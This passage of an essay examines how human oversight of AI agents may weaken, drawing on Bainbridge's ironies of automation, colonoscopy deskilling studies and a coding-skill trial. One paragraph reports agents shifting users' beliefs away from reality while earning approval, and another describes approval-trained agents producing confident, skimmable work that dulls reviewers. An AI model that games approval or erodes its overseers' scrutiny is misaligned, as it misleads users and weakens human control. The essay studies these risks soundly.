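Even so, being better at a role today does not guarantee that people will keep it. Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which needs little inspiration, but it accepts that a great researcher's judgement may not come from more data and computing power. The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study show that agents still needed to improve a lot in the summer of 2026, but they may well learn to detect faults and decide what to trust.

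### A result is good for someone

Suppose a future agent analyses the survey perfectly and reports that the programme costs £3,000 per person, raises earnings by £50 a month on average, and helps young men much more than older women. The department still has to decide whether that is worth the money. More analysis can't settle this, because the answer depends on whom the department wants to help, and the participants, the taxpayers and the minister may want different things.

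People's aims can also change. A new minister may care more about self-employment than about wages, and people often revise their criteria once they see a result. When agents make work easier, people also face new questions about what they want. Osmani can now have agents finish software projects he abandoned years ago, so he has to ask whether those projects are worth finishing and who would want them.

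One reply is that models may learn what people want. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that they were already writing down their unstated knowledge as context and standards for AI to follow. An agent that had read ten years of a department's decisions might predict the next one better than a newly hired official could.

This reply is convincing for small choices. If the department always wants to know how many people didn't answer, an agent can learn to report that number without being told each time. The reply is weaker for larger choices, because old decisions show what the department wanted in old circumstances, and an agent can't learn an aim that nobody has formed yet. Even an accurate prediction doesn't replace a decision. If a pollster predicts an election to within a point, the country still holds the election,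 because the votes give the winner the right to govern.

An agent may also change its user's aims while learning them. Mitchell and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of real conversations with Claude, in which some users' beliefs or values moved further from reality while the users rated the conversations favourably. An agent that learned mainly from approval could take such ratings as a sign that it had understood its user.

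The roles that belong to people will therefore last for as long as people want to keep them, and they may not always want to. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on factories and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) expected that people would always be substantially involved in automated systems, partly because some automation would cost more than it was worth and partly because the public wouldn't accept dangerous systems without a human component. But costs fall and attitudes change, as they did with lifts, which once had human operators. Officials could also lose the skill to oversee an agent. If a department let an agent renew small grants by itself, it would keep the power to stop the agent, but its officials might gradually forget how to tell when they should.

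### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with operators in industrial control rooms. She wrote that designers who see the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. In practice, the operator watches the system and takes over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may now perform like an inexperienced one. People also learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they remember little of what they learn only in a classroom. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have the skills gained that way.

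Watching is no easier, since studies of attention had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare events beyond about half an hour. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether it seems acceptable.

Only part of this applies to agents that write reports. Nobody has to take over a survey analysis within seconds, and the official can look up a method or ask a colleague. But the loss of knowledge is still a problem. Statisticians get better at spotting a bad comparison group by choosing a few themselves and discovering why they were bad, and a statistician who only reads agents' reports gets little of that experience.

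Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that the damage could get worse over time, because developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more work like that, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it.

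They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent requires people to authorise actions while following a plan with many steps. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not why practice wouldn't make people better at it. Their evidence also doesn't fully support their slogan, because most of it concerns people who used AI for a task, not people who supervised agents for months.

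### What studies of lost skill have found

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

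Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspects that overreliance on AI was part of the cause (Fortune, 2025), but the study's design can't establish that. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may have affected the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

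A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| What counts as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp (growth) of 5 mm or more |
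| Detection without AI, before | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Detection without AI, after | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
| When researchers measured "after" | While doctors still used AI on other days | Once doctors had stopped using AI |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that using AI may weaken doctors' unaided performance, but that the effect wears off once they stop. If so, people who oversee agents are closer to the Polish doctors, because they keep using AI. The two studies also used different tools and counted different growths, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

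AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with an AI tool later did better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites only the Polish study as evidence of lost skill, and treats the finding as a "signal" that needs further testing.

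In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. The trial tested how people learn a new skill, not whether they keep one they already have. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the 52 developers worked with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Those with AI then scored 50% on average in a quiz, compared with 67% for those without. The difference was especially clear in debugging (finding and fixing faults), the skill a code reviewer most needs. AI saved about two minutes, which was not a significant difference, according to UT Austin's *The problem isn't the tool*.

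Developers' scores seem to have depended on how they used the AI. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the developers chose how to use it, and the ones who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. The trial also covers only one library, so it can't show how years of working with agents affect people.

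Developers report both gains and losses. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge and the same share named reduced understanding of generated code, but about a fifth of those who described benefits mentioned understanding code better. Finished work won't show who has learned. Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that people who use AI to replace programming practice can produce the same results as people who use it to support practice, but end up with different skills. Yao's data on 10,419 users of a programming contest site suggest that a test without AI can distinguish the two groups, although Yao had to infer who used AI from patterns such as fewer failed attempts.

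### Does practice help?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if managers wouldn't accept that, having them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for overseeing agents. People would regularly do the underlying task without AI, move between assisted and unassisted work, take enforced breaks and share long runs between several reviewers. A reviewer who missed planted errors would get a rest, a different task or retraining. Employers could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They admit that this monitoring is a form of surveillance, that employers could misuse it, and that reviewers could learn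 to satisfy it without checking any better. Mitchell and colleagues drew these measures from research on other kinds of automation and ask researchers to test them on agents.

The Polish study suggests that rotation may not be enough to preserve skills. The tool was off on some days, so the doctors were already alternating between aided and unaided work, and they did nearly half of the later examinations in the study without AI. If AI caused the drop, that much unaided practice didn't prevent it, although the drop might have been larger without that practice. The practice may not have helped enough because doctors who miss an adenoma usually don't find out, and Bainbridge thought that people build up knowledge only when they can see how well it works. Zhou's hospital gives its doctors regular reports of their detection rates, which would at least let them see if they were getting worse.

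Practice also adds more time as agents improve. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task with a 20-hour loss from a missed fault, delegating took 5.48 hours when 30% of the agent's results were bad. Doing one task in ten by hand would add about 15 minutes per task on average. If only 10% of the results were bad, delegating would take 3.16 hours, and the same practice would add about 29 minutes. Reviewers would also get less practice from their ordinary work, because they would see a third as many bad results. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems in factories, which rarely needed anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

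People who have never learned the work need a way to learn it, rather than practice that maintains existing skills. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes designing coding tools so that developers learn from them while they work. More simply, the department could have a trainee make the main choices, such as the comparison group, before opening the agent's report. The trainee could then go over any differences from the agent's choices with a statistician and learn from the corrections.
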